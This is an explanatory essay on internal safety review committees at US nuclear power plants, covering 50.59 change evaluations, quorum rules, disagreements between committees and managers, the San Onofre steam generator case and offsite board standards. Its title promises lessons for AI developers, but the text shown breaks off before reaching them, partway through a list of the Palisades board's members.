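# Onsite and offsite safety review committees at US nuclear power plants, and what AI developers could take from them

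## The two review committees and the decisions that reach them

US nuclear power plants have long had two internal bodies that review safety. The onsite committee, which many companies call the plant operations review committee or PORC, consists mostly of the plant's own managers. It reviews proposed changes before the plant makes them and events soon after they happen. The offsite board works at company level and often has outside members. Plant documents variously call it a nuclear safety review board, a company nuclear review board or an offsite review committee. It reviews how safely the plant is running and reports its findings to senior management. Both bodies belong to the company that runs the plant, and for the most part neither can give orders.

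Which decisions reach them depends on how US law divides the work of nuclear safety between that company and the federal government.

### The licensee and the regulator

The licensee is the company that holds a plant's operating license, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues. Congress created the NRC in 1974 when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear energy. The NRC writes the requirements for the design, construction and operation of plants, licenses the plants and their control room operators, sets each plant's operating limits and inspects plants daily, but it does not run them.

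The licensee is primarily responsible for the safety of its plant. The *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the NRC published in May 2026, calls this the premise of the agency's regulatory programs. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Commission can issue a license only after determining that the applicant is equipped to observe the Commission's safety standards, agrees to do so, and will provide the technical information the Commission needs. Once the plant is running, the NRC can enforce those terms by issuing a notice of violation, which normally calls for corrective action and a written response. It can also impose a fine or issue an order that modifies, suspends or revokes the license.

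The licensee's staff know the equipment, decide hour by hour how to run it and can shut the reactor down at once, while inspectors see a sample of the work. The licensee acts on most decisions that affect safety without first sending them to the NRC, so it matters who inside the company checks them. Without some separate review, line management (the managers responsible for running the plant and producing electricity) would be checking its own work.

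### The documents that govern a plant

The NRC notes that binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licenses and orders, so the agency's numbered technical reports do not bind a licensee on their own. Four documents matter most for the review committees' work.

The operating license sets the terms on which the company may run the reactor. Only the NRC can change it, either by granting an amendment the company applies for or by issuing an order.

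The technical specifications are part of the license, so changing even one line requires a license amendment. They set operating limits, such as how long the reactor may keep running with an emergency pump out of service, and contain some administrative rules.

Amending a license is a fairly heavy procedure. The licensee applies, and the NRC gives public notice, consults the state, and then decides. Under *Issuance of amendment* in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC is guided by the same considerations that govern a first license. Opponents can ask for a hearing. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), hearing rules that the NRC published in November 2026 put most contested amendments on a track meant for applications with a 12-month review schedule. The rules put some simple amendments on a faster track, including those that rely on a standard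 change the agency has already approved.

In the final safety analysis report, the licensee describes the plant and presents analyses meant to show that it can withstand a defined set of accidents. The licensee may change the plant or procedures described in the report without the NRC's prior approval if the change passes the test in section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations. It must then update the report.

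The quality assurance program is the licensee's description, accepted by the NRC, of how it controls and checks safety-related work. Under section 50.54(a), the licensee needs NRC approval before making a revision that weakens the program (a "reduction in commitment"), but it may make other revisions by itself. Many licensees have moved the rules for their two committees out of the technical specifications and into this program.

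### How a 50.59 evaluation works

Since a license amendment takes months and a plant makes changes all the time, a great deal turns on the line between changes that need the NRC's approval and changes that do not. The licensee draws that line itself, case by case, by applying eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the text of section 50.59. In plain steps:

1. The licensee's engineers decide whether the proposal counts as a change at all. It does if it adds to, removes or modifies something in the plant or its procedures in a way that affects a design function, the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. Swapping a worn part for an identical one would normally drop out here. Tests and experiments that the safety analysis report does not cover come under the rule as well.
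2. They check whether another regulation has more specific criteria for this kind of change. If so, those criteria apply instead. Revisions to the quality assurance program, for example, go through section 50.54(a).
3. They check whether the proposal would require a change to the technical specifications. If it would, the licensee needs an amendment.
4. They test the proposal against eight criteria. If it meets even one, the licensee must obtain an amendment before going ahead.
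5. If it meets none, the licensee may proceed. It must keep a written evaluation that gives the basis for that conclusion, and at least every 24 months it must send the NRC a brief description of such changes with a summary of each evaluation.

The proposal meets one of the first four of the eight criteria if it would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the safety analysis report already covers, in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction, or in the consequences of either. The next two criteria cover proposals that could create an accident of a different type, or a malfunction with a different result, from any in the report. The seventh covers any change that would exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel. The eighth covers a departure from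 the calculation methods behind the plant's safety analyses.

Suppose a licensee wants to replace a valve that closes in ten seconds with a sturdier one that takes fifteen. If the technical specifications include the ten-second limit, the licensee must apply for an amendment. If they don't, its engineers work through the criteria. They might ask whether five more seconds would let more radioactive steam escape after a pipe break, and whether the new valve could stick in a way that deprives another system of water. If every answer is favorable, the licensee can install the valve without outside approval.

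A 50.59 evaluation determines who has to approve a change, not whether the change is wise. A poor modification can go ahead without a license amendment if it meets none of the eight criteria, and the eighth can require an amendment even for a better calculation method. Much of the evaluation also depends on judgment. The rule doesn't put a number on "minimal", and whether an accident is of a "different type" depends on how broadly the engineer defines the types. The baseline also moves, because the safety analysis report is treated as including changes the licensee has made since the last update. A long series of small increases could add up, and someone who reviews one package at a time would have trouble noticing.

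The NRC may not read about a change until nearly two years after the licensee made it, and then only in a short summary. Inspectors can ask for the full record sooner, but they choose which changes to look at. NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) gives them guidance on which changes need a recorded evaluation and which need prior approval. If a change passes the test, only the licensee's own people are sure to examine it before it takes effect. At most plants, they include the onsite committee.

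The present criteria date from a rule the NRC published in the Federal Register in 1999. Before that, a licensee needed approval if a change affected the technical specifications or involved an "unreviewed safety question", a phrase common in plant records of the 1980s and 1990s. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed NRC rule, would let licensees use numerical risk results to show that an increase in accident frequency or equipment malfunction is no more than minimal. It would also let them make some changes of calculation method that now need NRC review, if they adopt an acceptable program for checking their models. The proposal includes optional, streamlined quality assurance criteria for applicants who meet certain conditions. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* dates the proposal to July 1, 2026, and quotes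 the NRC's chairman as aiming for Commission review of a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. If the changes to 50.59 are adopted, more decisions will take effect after review by only the licensee's own reviewers.

### Who sits on each body

The members of the onsite committee are typically the heads of the plant's departments, such as operations, maintenance, engineering and radiation protection. A valid decision requires a quorum, which sets both the number and the mix of members who must attend. The committee meets often because certain work cannot go ahead until it has met. It reviews 50.59 evaluations, unusual tests, changes to important procedures and applications for license amendments in advance, and reviews significant events and violations of the technical specifications after they occur. It advises the plant manager, who makes the decision. The members know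 the plant very well, but they are also line managers, so a member judging whether a repair can wait may have a schedule that depends on the answer.

The offsite board is made up of senior people from elsewhere in the company and, at many companies, outsiders with long experience of running plants. One example is Joel Gebbie, a retired chief nuclear officer who now consults and has assisted utilities with offsite safety review boards, according to his biography from Holtec International, a nuclear company. The board usually meets a few times a year. It reviews the plant's record over months, including the onsite committee's work, and advises executives above the plant manager. *Streamlined Use of Off-Site Review Committee*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, describes the board's aim as external oversight that provides an accurate picture of plant performance.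 It also proposes removing the formal licensing requirement for the board.

### Auditors, INPO and the NRC's advisory committee

Plants receive a good deal of other scrutiny, and outsiders easily mistake some of it for the work of the two review bodies.

| Body | Whose it is | What it examines | Who receives its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onsite committee | The licensee | Particular changes, tests and events | The plant manager |
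| Offsite board | The licensee, often with outside members | Safety performance over time | Senior management |
| Quality assurance auditors | The licensee | Whether work meets written requirements | Company management |
| INPO evaluation team | The nuclear industry | Plant performance against industry standards | The licensee's executives |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | The federal government | Reactor applications and safety questions before the NRC | The NRC's commissioners |

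Quality assurance auditors are the most similar to the committees, since they too work for the licensee and must have no direct responsibility for the area they audit. They mainly check conformance. An auditor might find that a 50.59 evaluation lacks a required signature, or that its author had not completed the training, while the onsite committee has to consider whether the evaluation's reasoning is sound. Offsite boards commonly read audit reports, which makes auditing and committee review harder to tell apart.

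The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the US industry's own body for setting standards and evaluating plants. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other companies, visit at intervals and compare a plant with what the industry regards as good practice. They have no part in approving particular changes. A licensee cannot choose the members of an INPO team the way it chooses those of its offsite board.

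The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is a group of experts that reviews reactor safety and advises the NRC. No licensee controls it, although its name is the most easily confused with those of the licensees' own committees. Congress established it in 1957 and capped it at 15 members. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that it has lately had nine members, and that in November 2026 the NRC published a rule limiting it to the reviews the agency considers required by statute. The rule would take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments. It drops the provision for referring license amendments to the committee, although the Commission could still ask for a particular review. Changes that a licensee approves itself under 50.59 do not go to the committee for approval.

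### What gives advice its force

A plant manager can go ahead despite the onsite committee's objections, and a chief nuclear officer can read the offsite board's report and do nothing about it. If these bodies mostly advise, what makes anyone act on the advice?

If the license or the quality assurance program requires the onsite committee to review a certain kind of change, the NRC can cite a licensee that skips the review. But the requirement is only that the review take place, not that it be thorough. A committee that approves every package in ten minutes may satisfy it on paper just as well as one that sends half of them back.

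The rest of the committees' influence has to come from how the company sets them up. It could require the plant manager to explain in writing any decision to overrule the committee, and to send the explanation to someone more senior. It could keep minutes detailed enough for an inspector to follow the argument. It could appoint board members whose careers do not depend on the people they criticize, though such members will know less about the plant than the managers who work there every day. These measures make the committees' advice harder to ignore, but they don't give the committees a veto. How much harder depends on whether the executive receiving the advice wants to hear bad news.

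## The onsite committee: how plant managers review changes before they are made

Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. On November 10, 1975, eleven months after the company applied, the NRC amended both licenses and replaced the administrative section of the technical specifications (NRC, 1975). About two pages of the new section cover a Plant Operation Review Committee and give a fairly complete picture of what such a committee could and could not do. The company would have to apply for another amendment even to change the committee's quorum.

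### The Peach Bottom rules, clause by clause

The committee advises the station superintendent, as Peach Bottom then called its plant manager, on "all matters related to nuclear safety". The rules give it no power to approve a change, stop a job or shut down a reactor.

The committee has nine members. The superintendent chairs it and also receives its advice. The other members are the assistant superintendent, a shift superintendent and six engineers, who cover technical support, maintenance, results (performance testing), the reactor, instruments and controls, and health physics (radiation protection) and chemistry.

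The committee must meet at least once a calendar month, and the chairman can call other meetings. A quorum is the chairman and four members or their alternates. The chairman appoints temporary alternates in writing, and no more than two may take part at a time.

Before the plant acts, the committee reviews:

- the procedures that the technical specifications require, changes to them, and any other procedure that the superintendent thinks affects nuclear safety;
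- tests and experiments that affect nuclear safety;
- all proposed changes to the technical specifications;
- changes to plant systems or equipment that affect nuclear safety.

Before the committee sees a proposal for a new pump motor, someone has to decide whether the change would "affect nuclear safety." For equipment, the rules don't specify who makes that decision. If an engineer wrongly decides that a change doesn't affect nuclear safety, the committee may never hear of it.

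Most of the committee's other work is reviewing past operations. It must investigate every violation of the technical specifications and send the superintendent's superiors and the chairman of the offsite committee a report recommending how to prevent a repeat. It also checks plant operations for hazards, carries out special investigations at the offsite chairman's request, and reviews the security and emergency plans.

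The committee has three tasks under the heading of authority, all done in writing. It recommends that the superintendent approve or disapprove each item on the list above, determines whether the item involves an "unreviewed safety question" (until 1999, the test for needing NRC approval), and reports disagreements with the superintendent.

The committee keeps minutes of every meeting and sends copies to the superintendent's superiors and the offsite committee's chairman. The rules don't specify what the minutes must contain, so a one-line record that the committee reviewed and recommended a package would apparently be enough, even if two members had argued against it.

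### Who can make up a quorum

An organization chart that accompanies the Peach Bottom rules puts all eight of the other members below the superintendent. Leaving alternates aside, every minimum quorum therefore consists of the superintendent and four of his subordinates.

Some of these groups are narrower than others. On the chart, the reactor, instrument and health physics engineers report to the technical engineer. Those four and the superintendent make a valid quorum of five. Three members would then be meeting with both their boss and their boss's boss, and nobody would be there from maintenance or from the shifts that operate the reactor. The quorum clause sets a number and requires the chairman's presence, but not a mix of disciplines.

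Alternates can make the group narrower still. If two regular members are away, the superintendent can choose who fills both places. He and his two alternates would then hold three of the five seats. That is enough to decide a matter by simple majority, though the rules don't say how the committee reaches a decision.

Under a later edition of the rules, Philadelphia Electric Company's committee grew to eleven members, and the additions included an operations engineer and an outage manager. The quorum stayed at five, so fewer than half of the members could act for the whole committee.

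It may be reasonable for the committee to consist mostly of the plant manager's subordinates. A committee that meets every month, and sometimes at short notice, needs people who are on site and know the equipment, and nearly all of those people work for the plant manager. They also have their own reasons to object to a bad change, since the maintenance engineer will have to repair the changed equipment and the shift superintendent will have to operate it. When the manager chairs the meeting, he hears their objections himself instead of reading a summary. But all of this depends on how he takes bad news, because he also has a large say in everyone's next promotion. A quorum rule can ensure that enough members are present, but it can't make them independent of the manager, and Peach Bottom's rule included nothing meant to do so.

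### When the committee and the manager disagree

The rules contain one protection against a superintendent who ignores his committee. If the two disagree, the committee must give "immediate written notification" to the head of the company's generation division or his assistant, and to the offsite committee. The division head was the superintendent's boss, and the offsite committee's chairman was one level above the division head. But the same sentence gives the superintendent "responsibility for resolution of such disagreements", so he still makes the final decision.

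The specifications define "immediate" without setting a deadline in hours. The committee must start the required action as soon as it reasonably can, depending on how important the action is and what else the staff must do to keep the reactor safe.

The duty to write also falls only on the committee. The superintendent doesn't have to give his reasons or wait for a reply before going ahead, and his boss doesn't have to send one. The boss could order him to stop, but that power comes from the company's chain of command. The notice only makes the boss more likely to know there is something to stop.

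Getting a notice written is also difficult. The rule covers disagreement between the committee and the superintendent, so one engineer's objection doesn't trigger it. Enough members have to oppose their own manager at a meeting he is chairing, and then put their disagreement in a letter to his boss. If a plant's files contain no such letters after ten years, an inspector could not tell from the files alone whether the members had always agreed with the manager or had learned not to press their objections.

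Other plants wrote the rule differently. Southern California Edison's *Quality Assurance Program* (1996) covered San Onofre, in California, and Duke Power's *Selected Licensee Commitments Manual* (1996) covered McGuire, in North Carolina. NRC's *Amendment to Facility Operating License* (1992) shows Peach Bottom's rule still in force, with new job titles.

| Plant and year | Deadline for written notice | Who receives it | Who decides |
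|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom, 1975 | "Immediate" | Head of the generation division or his assistant; offsite committee | Station superintendent |
| Peach Bottom, 1992 | "Immediate" | Site vice president, or the senior vice president if he is absent; offsite board | Plant manager |
| San Onofre, 1996 | 24 hours | Vice president for engineering and technical services; supervisor of the Nuclear Safety Group, the company's independent reviewers | Vice president for engineering and technical services |
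| McGuire, 1996 | No rule on disagreement | No rule on disagreement | Station manager or another designated manager, on the committee's recommendation |

San Onofre's version is the strongest of these on paper. The vice president for nuclear generation chaired the onsite committee and received its advice, much as the superintendent did at Peach Bottom. But if the committee disagreed with him, the decision went to another vice president, who had no responsibility for generating power. This second vice president was still not an outsider. Both men reported to the same executive vice president, and the second was in charge of the company's design engineers, so in a dispute about a design he might be judging his own department's work.

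San Onofre's rule seems the better arrangement, because it keeps one person responsible for the answer while taking the decision away from the plant manager, who has a schedule to meet and the most to lose from a delay. There is still a case for leaving the decision with him. Under the Peach Bottom rules, he is responsible for the overall operation of the plant. If someone in another office can reverse him, he may have to run equipment in a way he thinks is wrong, and after an accident each can blame the other. A dispute may also need settling in the middle of the night, though a second vice president can be reached by telephone.

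However, it applied to fewer decisions. By 1996 San Onofre's onsite committee was no longer assigned to review proposed equipment changes. A single designated reviewer checked each one instead. The committee investigated violations, reviewed events that the company had to report to the NRC, looked for hazards, did special reviews on request, and judged whether the plant could keep running with parts of its protection system in bypass. Peach Bottom's committee reviewed far more proposals before the plant acted on them, but could do less when its manager disagreed.

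### A valve change, from proposal to decision

Suppose an engineer at Peach Bottom in 1976 wants to replace the valve from the earlier example, which closes in ten seconds, with the sturdier one that takes fifteen. The plant and its rules are real, but the valve and the numbers that follow are invented.

The engineer puts together a package with drawings, the reason for the change, a test to run after installation, a list of procedures to revise, and a 50.59 evaluation that uses the criteria of the time. Under the definition Southern California Edison was still using in 1996, a change was an unreviewed safety question if it might increase the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction already covered by the safety analysis, might allow a different type of accident or malfunction, or reduced the safety margin on which a technical specification was based.

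The plant's accident analysis assumes that the steam stops escaping within 20 seconds of a pipe break. The engineer sees that 15 seconds is five seconds under that limit and answers no to each part of the test.

Five people attend the committee meeting: the superintendent, his assistant, and the maintenance, technical and reactor engineers. The reactor engineer asks when the 20 seconds allowed by the analysis begin. They begin at the break, and the instruments take six seconds to detect it and signal the valve. The old valve stopped the steam 16 seconds after the break, but the new one would take 21 seconds, one second too long.

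Everyone except the superintendent votes to recommend disapproval, and the committee records in writing that the change appears to involve an unreviewed safety question. The superintendent decides what happens next.

He can send the package back. The engineer might then find a stronger actuator that closes the new valve in 12 seconds, which cuts the total to 18, and the committee might recommend the revised package a month later.

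Or the superintendent can decide that one second makes no difference, because the analysis has plenty of margin elsewhere, and sign the approval. The committee sends its notice to the generation division and the offsite committee, but the mechanics may install the valve before anyone has read it. The superintendent's approval settles the matter inside the plant but doesn't bind the NRC. If the change did involve an unreviewed safety question, the company has violated section 50.59, whatever he and the committee thought.

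In this case, the committee contributed one question, from someone who worked on a different part of the plant. If the reactor engineer had been away that day, the other four members and any alternate the superintendent appointed would still have made a quorum, and the package might well have passed.

### Qualified reviewers at Duke Power

A committee with a list as long as Peach Bottom's has a lot to read. *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), from the NRC Office of the Inspector General, gives a sense of the volume, though its figures come from a later period. Licensees carried out about 475 screenings per reactor per year but only about five full 50.59 evaluations. In a screening, an engineer decides whether a proposal needs a full evaluation. A committee that met monthly would have about 40 screenings per reactor to read at each meeting if it reviewed them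 all, but only about one evaluation per reactor every ten weeks if it left the screenings out.

Duke Power dealt with the volume at McGuire by handing much of the reading to individuals. These "Qualified Reviewers" were supervisory staff who had completed a training program for the job and been designated by the site vice president. They read the station's procedures and had to decide in every case whether people from other disciplines should review the procedure too. Once engineers had reviewed the design of an equipment modification, the rules allowed the station manager or the engineering manager to approve it without a committee vote. One of three superintendents could also approve it if the station manager had designated him.

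The committee was responsible for only a few kinds of review. Before final approval, it reviewed tests and experiments that the safety analysis report did not cover, and proposed changes to the license and technical specifications. It also reviewed certain decisions to rely on equipment with a known fault, including cases in which the plant intended to ask the NRC not to enforce a limit. After events, it checked whether the plant's corrective actions had worked. The site vice president could assign it other reviews. The site vice president also appointed its members, who came from safety assurance, engineering, and the station manager's staff. A quorum was the chairperson and three other members, and all four could come from the station manager's staff.

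The argument for individual reviewers is partly about time and partly about responsibility. One person who knows the subject can spend a day on a procedure, while nine managers with 40 packages to review can give each only a few minutes. An individual reviewer also puts their name on the result. In a group, each member can assume that somebody else has read the calculation, and if it turns out to be wrong, it is hard to say whose error it was. Taking routine reviews away from the committee leaves it more time for decisions such as whether to run with a degraded pump.

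The valve example is the argument for using a committee. An expert on valves could have checked that package carefully and still compared 15 with 20. Duke's reviewers could call in other disciplines, but only if they realized that another discipline was involved, and specialists are least likely to suspect errors that cross from one specialty into another. A reviewer may also be close to the author. At San Onofre, Southern California Edison required only that the reviewer be someone other than the designer, and allowed both to come from the same organization. A department manager on a committee has less time, but is harder for a project team to ignore.

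Peach Bottom moved part of the way toward Duke's model. Under the NRC amendments of May 1992, a new or changed procedure normally went first to a Station Qualified Reviewer, who could not be the author but could be the author's colleague. It then went to the superintendent in charge of that area, who decided whether it needed a 50.59 evaluation and could approve it himself unless it did, in which case it went to the committee. The committee still reviewed all administrative procedures and all equipment changes that affected nuclear safety, and it could choose to review any other procedure directly. Later, Exelon/AmerGen proposed a similar division of labor at Oyster Creek in New Jersey and at Three Mile Island's Unit 1, with qualified reviewers for technical review and the onsite committee for independent safety review.

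A mixed system like this uses people's time well, and it is probably what most plants need. But it depends heavily on correctly deciding which changes go to the committee. At Peach Bottom after 1992, one superintendent's answer to one question determined whether anyone outside his area was certain to look at a new operating procedure. The committee could check his judgment by pulling some of the procedures he had decided did not need its review, but it was not required to.

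### The San Onofre steam generators

At San Onofre, a much larger change depended on how the licensee, Southern California Edison, classified it. The plant's two working reactors, Units 2 and 3, each had two steam generators. These are heat exchangers about 65 feet tall in which hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water outside them. The tube walls keep radioactive water out of the steam that drives the turbine. By the early 2000s the original tubes were wearing out, and Edison decided to replace all four generators at an expected cost of about $680 million.

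The new generators differed from the old ones. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350 and weighed 23.6 tons more. The tubes were made of a different alloy, and the bars meant to stop them vibrating had a new design. In June 2006 the company told the NRC that it intended to replace the generators under section 50.59. It concluded in its evaluation that it could go ahead without a license amendment. This was common. Of the 65 plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced theirs under 50.59 since 1989, and only six had obtained an amendment first.

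Contractors installed the Unit 2 generators between September 2009 and April 2010, and the Unit 3 generators between October 2010 and February 2011. On January 31, 2012, operators shut down Unit 3 because one tube was leaking. Inspectors found that tubes had rubbed against one another and against their supports. Eight tubes in Unit 3 failed pressure tests, which meant they could have broken in some accidents. Unit 2, already shut down for refueling, also had unexpected wear. In June 2013 the company announced that it would close both reactors permanently.

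The NRC examined the classification and the design separately. Its inspectors had looked at the Unit 2 package in 2009, as one of 35 items in a routine sample, and found nothing wrong with its classification. After the leak, a special inspection team found that the evaluation had not properly dealt with two changes in calculation method. In November 2012 the team concluded that neither change had required an amendment, but it recorded a minor violation because the company's written reasons for that conclusion were incorrect. In December 2013 the NRC issued a more serious violation, of low to moderate safety significance, because the company had failed to verify that the Unit 3 design would withstand the flow of water and steam and the vibration it caused.

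The Inspector General, who investigates the NRC's own conduct, was dissatisfied with the agency's handling of the classification, and the 2014 report describes the 2009 inspection as a missed opportunity. NRC specialists who reread the package after the shutdown found conclusions without enough support, and changes of method that the company should have considered for screening but had not listed. The report also criticizes the special team's reasoning about the two methods. The rule lets a licensee switch to another method without approval if the NRC has approved that method for the "intended" application, but the team had relied on approvals for "similar" applications at other plants.

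NRC officials gave the Inspector General different answers about whether San Onofre had needed an amendment. The leader of the special team and the deputy head of the regional office thought it had not, based on what the inspectors had sampled. The acting head of reactor regulation said he could not tell because of gaps in the record. The region's former deputy head believed that the company should have asked for an amendment and that the NRC would not have approved the design. Only his opinion implies that a different classification would have saved the plant, and he gave it in hindsight. If the company had requested an amendment, NRC reviewers would at least have seen the design before installation, but it is a guess whether they would have caught the vibration problem. That would have been much harder than the special team's task of looking for the cause of a known failure.

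The NRC's staff did their own review of the lessons, which included the Inspector General's criticisms. In March 2015 the NRC (2015) reported that the review had led to 17 actions, including some to better ensure that plants comply with section 50.59 and to identify design problems earlier.

The record contains little about what San Onofre's own review bodies did. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the plant's 50.59 procedure made a Nuclear Oversight Board, which reported to plant management, responsible for reviewing whether evaluations were adequate, so the steam generator evaluations fell within its duties. The Inspector General's chronology of the replacement includes no meeting, vote or objection by that board, but this doesn't show that the board approved the package without much thought or that it never saw it. If the board did see the package, it would have had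 the same problem as the NRC's inspectors in 2009, because some of the changes that mattered were not on the list. To find them, a member would have had to know the old calculations well enough to ask what was missing.

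## The offsite board: outside members, subjects of review and reporting lines

People who work at a plant every day can get used to its faults. A 1976 American Nuclear Society standard on managing operating plants required a program of reviews that would, among other things, "detect trends which may not be apparent to a day-to-day observer." At many plants, the offsite board did much of this reviewing.

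The standard, first called ANSI N18.7 and later ANS-3.2, is voluntary. So is Regulatory Guide 1.33, in which the NRC's staff state which edition of the standard they accept. In the guide's latest version, NRC's *Quality Assurance Program Requirements (Operation)* (2013), the staff note that a licensee may use other methods if it can show that they satisfy the regulations. The regulations set 18 criteria for a quality assurance program, including one each for audits, corrective action and records, but none for review boards. Plants have offsite boards mainly because their licensees committed to independent review in the technical specifications or the quality assurance program. In 2016, the industry proposed removing that commitment.

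### Seven editions of one standard

Work on the standard began in 1969, before there were formal quality assurance requirements for running a plant, according to the foreword to the American Nuclear Society's *Managerial, Administrative, and Quality Assurance Controls for the Operational Phase* (2012). In November 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, endorsed a draft along with a separate standard on quality assurance. The two committees responsible then tried to produce a single document, and the result was the 1976 edition.

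| Edition | Main change | NRC or AEC endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | First edition | Yes, as a draft, in November 1972 |
| 1976 | Combined operating controls with quality assurance | Yes, in Revision 2 of the guide, February 1978 |
| 1982 | Added lessons from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island | No |
| 1988 | Gave more weight to operations than to construction | No |
| 1994 | Continued the same approach | No |
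| 2006 | Rearranged to match newer quality standards | No |
| 2012 | Left design and construction to another standard; added alternatives the NRC had approved | Yes, in Revision 3 of the guide, June 2013 |

The date of Revision 2 comes from the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*. The NRC endorsed no newer edition of the standard for the next 35 years, so a licensee that followed the guide exactly in 2012 was using rules written before Three Mile Island. Few licensees did, and many got NRC approval for their own alternatives. The 2012 edition incorporated alternatives of that kind, so an exception negotiated by one company could become part of the standard for everyone.

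Even after 2013, an existing plant could keep using Revision 2, and therefore the 1976 edition, as long as the basis of its license did not change. The NRC's staff wrote that they had no plans to require anyone to switch.

Nine of the 15 members of the working group that prepared the 2012 edition came from companies that ran nuclear plants, and one came from the NRC. This mix is normal for an industry standard, and the members knew how reviews worked in practice. It may also help explain why the rules leave so much to the licensee.

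### How many members, and from where

*Nuclear Generation Quality Assurance Program Description* is a template from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) that a company can fill in to produce its own quality assurance program. It includes rules for independent review that NEI offered as equivalent to the NRC's positions in Revision 2. A company can choose either a standing committee, the familiar offsite board, or a looser arrangement in which one or more groups inside the company do the reviews and a separate team periodically checks their results.

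| | Standing committee | Company review groups, checked by a team |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At least five members | No minimum |
| Limit on plant staff | Only a minority may come from the plant's own organization | The team must be independent of the organizations responsible for the work, and of cost and schedule |
| Attendance | Chair or alternate chair, plus two members | No rule |
| Frequency | Every quarter during initial operation, then at least twice a year | Management decides when the team reviews |
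| Outside help | Consultants for complex problems beyond the members' expertise | Consultants where the team lacks expertise |
| Results | Committee documents its meetings and reports to a level above the plant manager | Team reports to "responsible management" |

The template requires plant staff to be a minority of the committee's members, but not of those attending a meeting. On a committee of five, two members may come from the plant. If only those two and the chair attend, the meeting is valid and plant staff are two of the three people present. A nine-member committee could also meet with three people, all from the plant. A company could easily close this gap by requiring that plant staff also be a minority of those present.

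The expertise requirements are modest. The chair of a standing committee needs a bachelor's degree in engineering or a related science and six years of combined managerial and technical experience. Each member needs five years of experience in a relevant field. The template lists twelve fields, including plant operations, metallurgy, chemistry, radiological safety and emergency planning. Members who review technical problems need a degree, but those who review areas such as training or administrative controls need only a high school diploma. Five people are unlikely to cover twelve fields well, so small committees probably use the provision for consultants often.

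None of this requires anyone from outside the company, so outside membership is a custom. NEI's template defines an independent review as one by people who have no direct responsibility for the work they are reviewing. A vice president from headquarters or a maintenance manager from a sister plant would meet that definition. The 1976 standard let a company appoint committee members "from within or outside the owner organization", and when NEI compared its template with the standard line by line, it classed that passage as general guidance containing no requirement. A company with ten plants can draw experienced people who have never worked at the plant under review from its own staff, but a company with only one plant may have to hire them from outside.

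### What the board must review

Under NEI's template, the independent reviewers examine:

- proposed changes to the plant as the safety analysis report describes it, including whether the change needs NRC approval;
- tests and experiments that the report does not describe, before the plant carries them out;
- proposed changes to the technical specifications and license amendments that bear on nuclear safety, before the licensee submits them, unless the change is identical to one already approved;
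- violations and events that the licensee must report to the NRC, including the results of any investigation;
- corrective actions for significant problems;
- internal audit reports and, every 24 months, the adequacy of the audit program itself;
- any nuclear safety matter that a senior site manager or a member of the review body raises.

The last item is the most useful to a skeptical member, because it lets one person put a subject on the agenda without a vote. At Peach Bottom in 1975, by contrast, the onsite committee had to disagree as a body with the superintendent before it could send his superiors a written objection.

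Several of the other items overlap with the onsite committee's work. An offsite committee that meets twice a year cannot hold up every test until its next meeting, but it can delegate the reading to a few members between meetings or call an extra meeting. The looser arrangement avoids this problem because full-time staff can review items as they arrive.

Reviewers also depend on the plant for part of what they see. Under the template, plant staff screen documents for those that need independent review before they take effect, and the plant manager is responsible for promptly referring other matters. The board can ask for more, but its members must first suspect that something is missing. Audit reports can help them notice.

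### Reviews without a standing committee

The 1976 standard described committees as a temporary arrangement. According to the standard, companies had used them because few people had nuclear experience, and a committee let a company share those people out. The supply of trained people was growing, so the standard advised fast-growing companies to treat the committee as an interim measure and set up permanent review units early.

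Engineers in a permanent unit can spend a week on one calculation, and they don't have to learn about the plant again at every meeting. But they are employees, and in NEI's version of the looser arrangement, management decides when the checking team reviews their work, what it looks at and who belongs to it. An executive who didn't want a close look at maintenance could send the team to look at training. A standing committee's minimum number of meetings and fixed list of subjects make that harder.

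Nuclear Management Company operated six Midwestern stations, including Palisades in Michigan (NRC, *Approval of Nuclear Management Company Quality Assurance Topical Report*). In October 2003 it asked the NRC to approve a common quality assurance program for all six. The proposal also weakened the company's commitment to offsite review committees. In a request for additional information (RAI), NRC staff asked the company to go through the standard's list of subjects one at a time. For each, it had to name the part of the organization that would do the review and the procedure it would follow, or justify not reviewing that subject (Nuclear Management Company, *Responses to NRC RAI Questions*). The NRC gave its approval in January 2005 (NRC, *Approval of Nuclear Management Company Request for a Reduction in Commitment*, 2005).

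Going through the subjects one by one was a sensible way to make sure each was still reviewed when a committee lost its formal role. It could not show whether the new reviewers would be as willing to criticize as the old committee.

The NRC's guidance later became less explicit about independent review. According to NEI, the 2007 version of the agency's plan for reviewing new applicants' quality assurance programs had a paragraph on setting up an independent review program. A 2015 revision, *Quality Assurance Program Description*, divides quality assurance into 22 areas, and independent review is not one of them, though NRC reviewers could still raise it under another heading.

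### The board at Palisades

Palisades, now owned by Holtec International, has a Nuclear Safety Review Board whose chair and members come from elsewhere in the industry. Holtec names three people:

- Michael Rencheck, the chair, was chief executive of the Canadian operator Bruce Power from 2016 to 2024, and its executive vice chairman until June 2026. Before that he held senior posts at AREVA, a French nuclear supplier.
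- Edward Callan was a plant manager at Limerick in Pennsylvania and later the vice president in charge of Three Mile Island. He also spent part of his career as Exelon's vice president for nuclear oversight.
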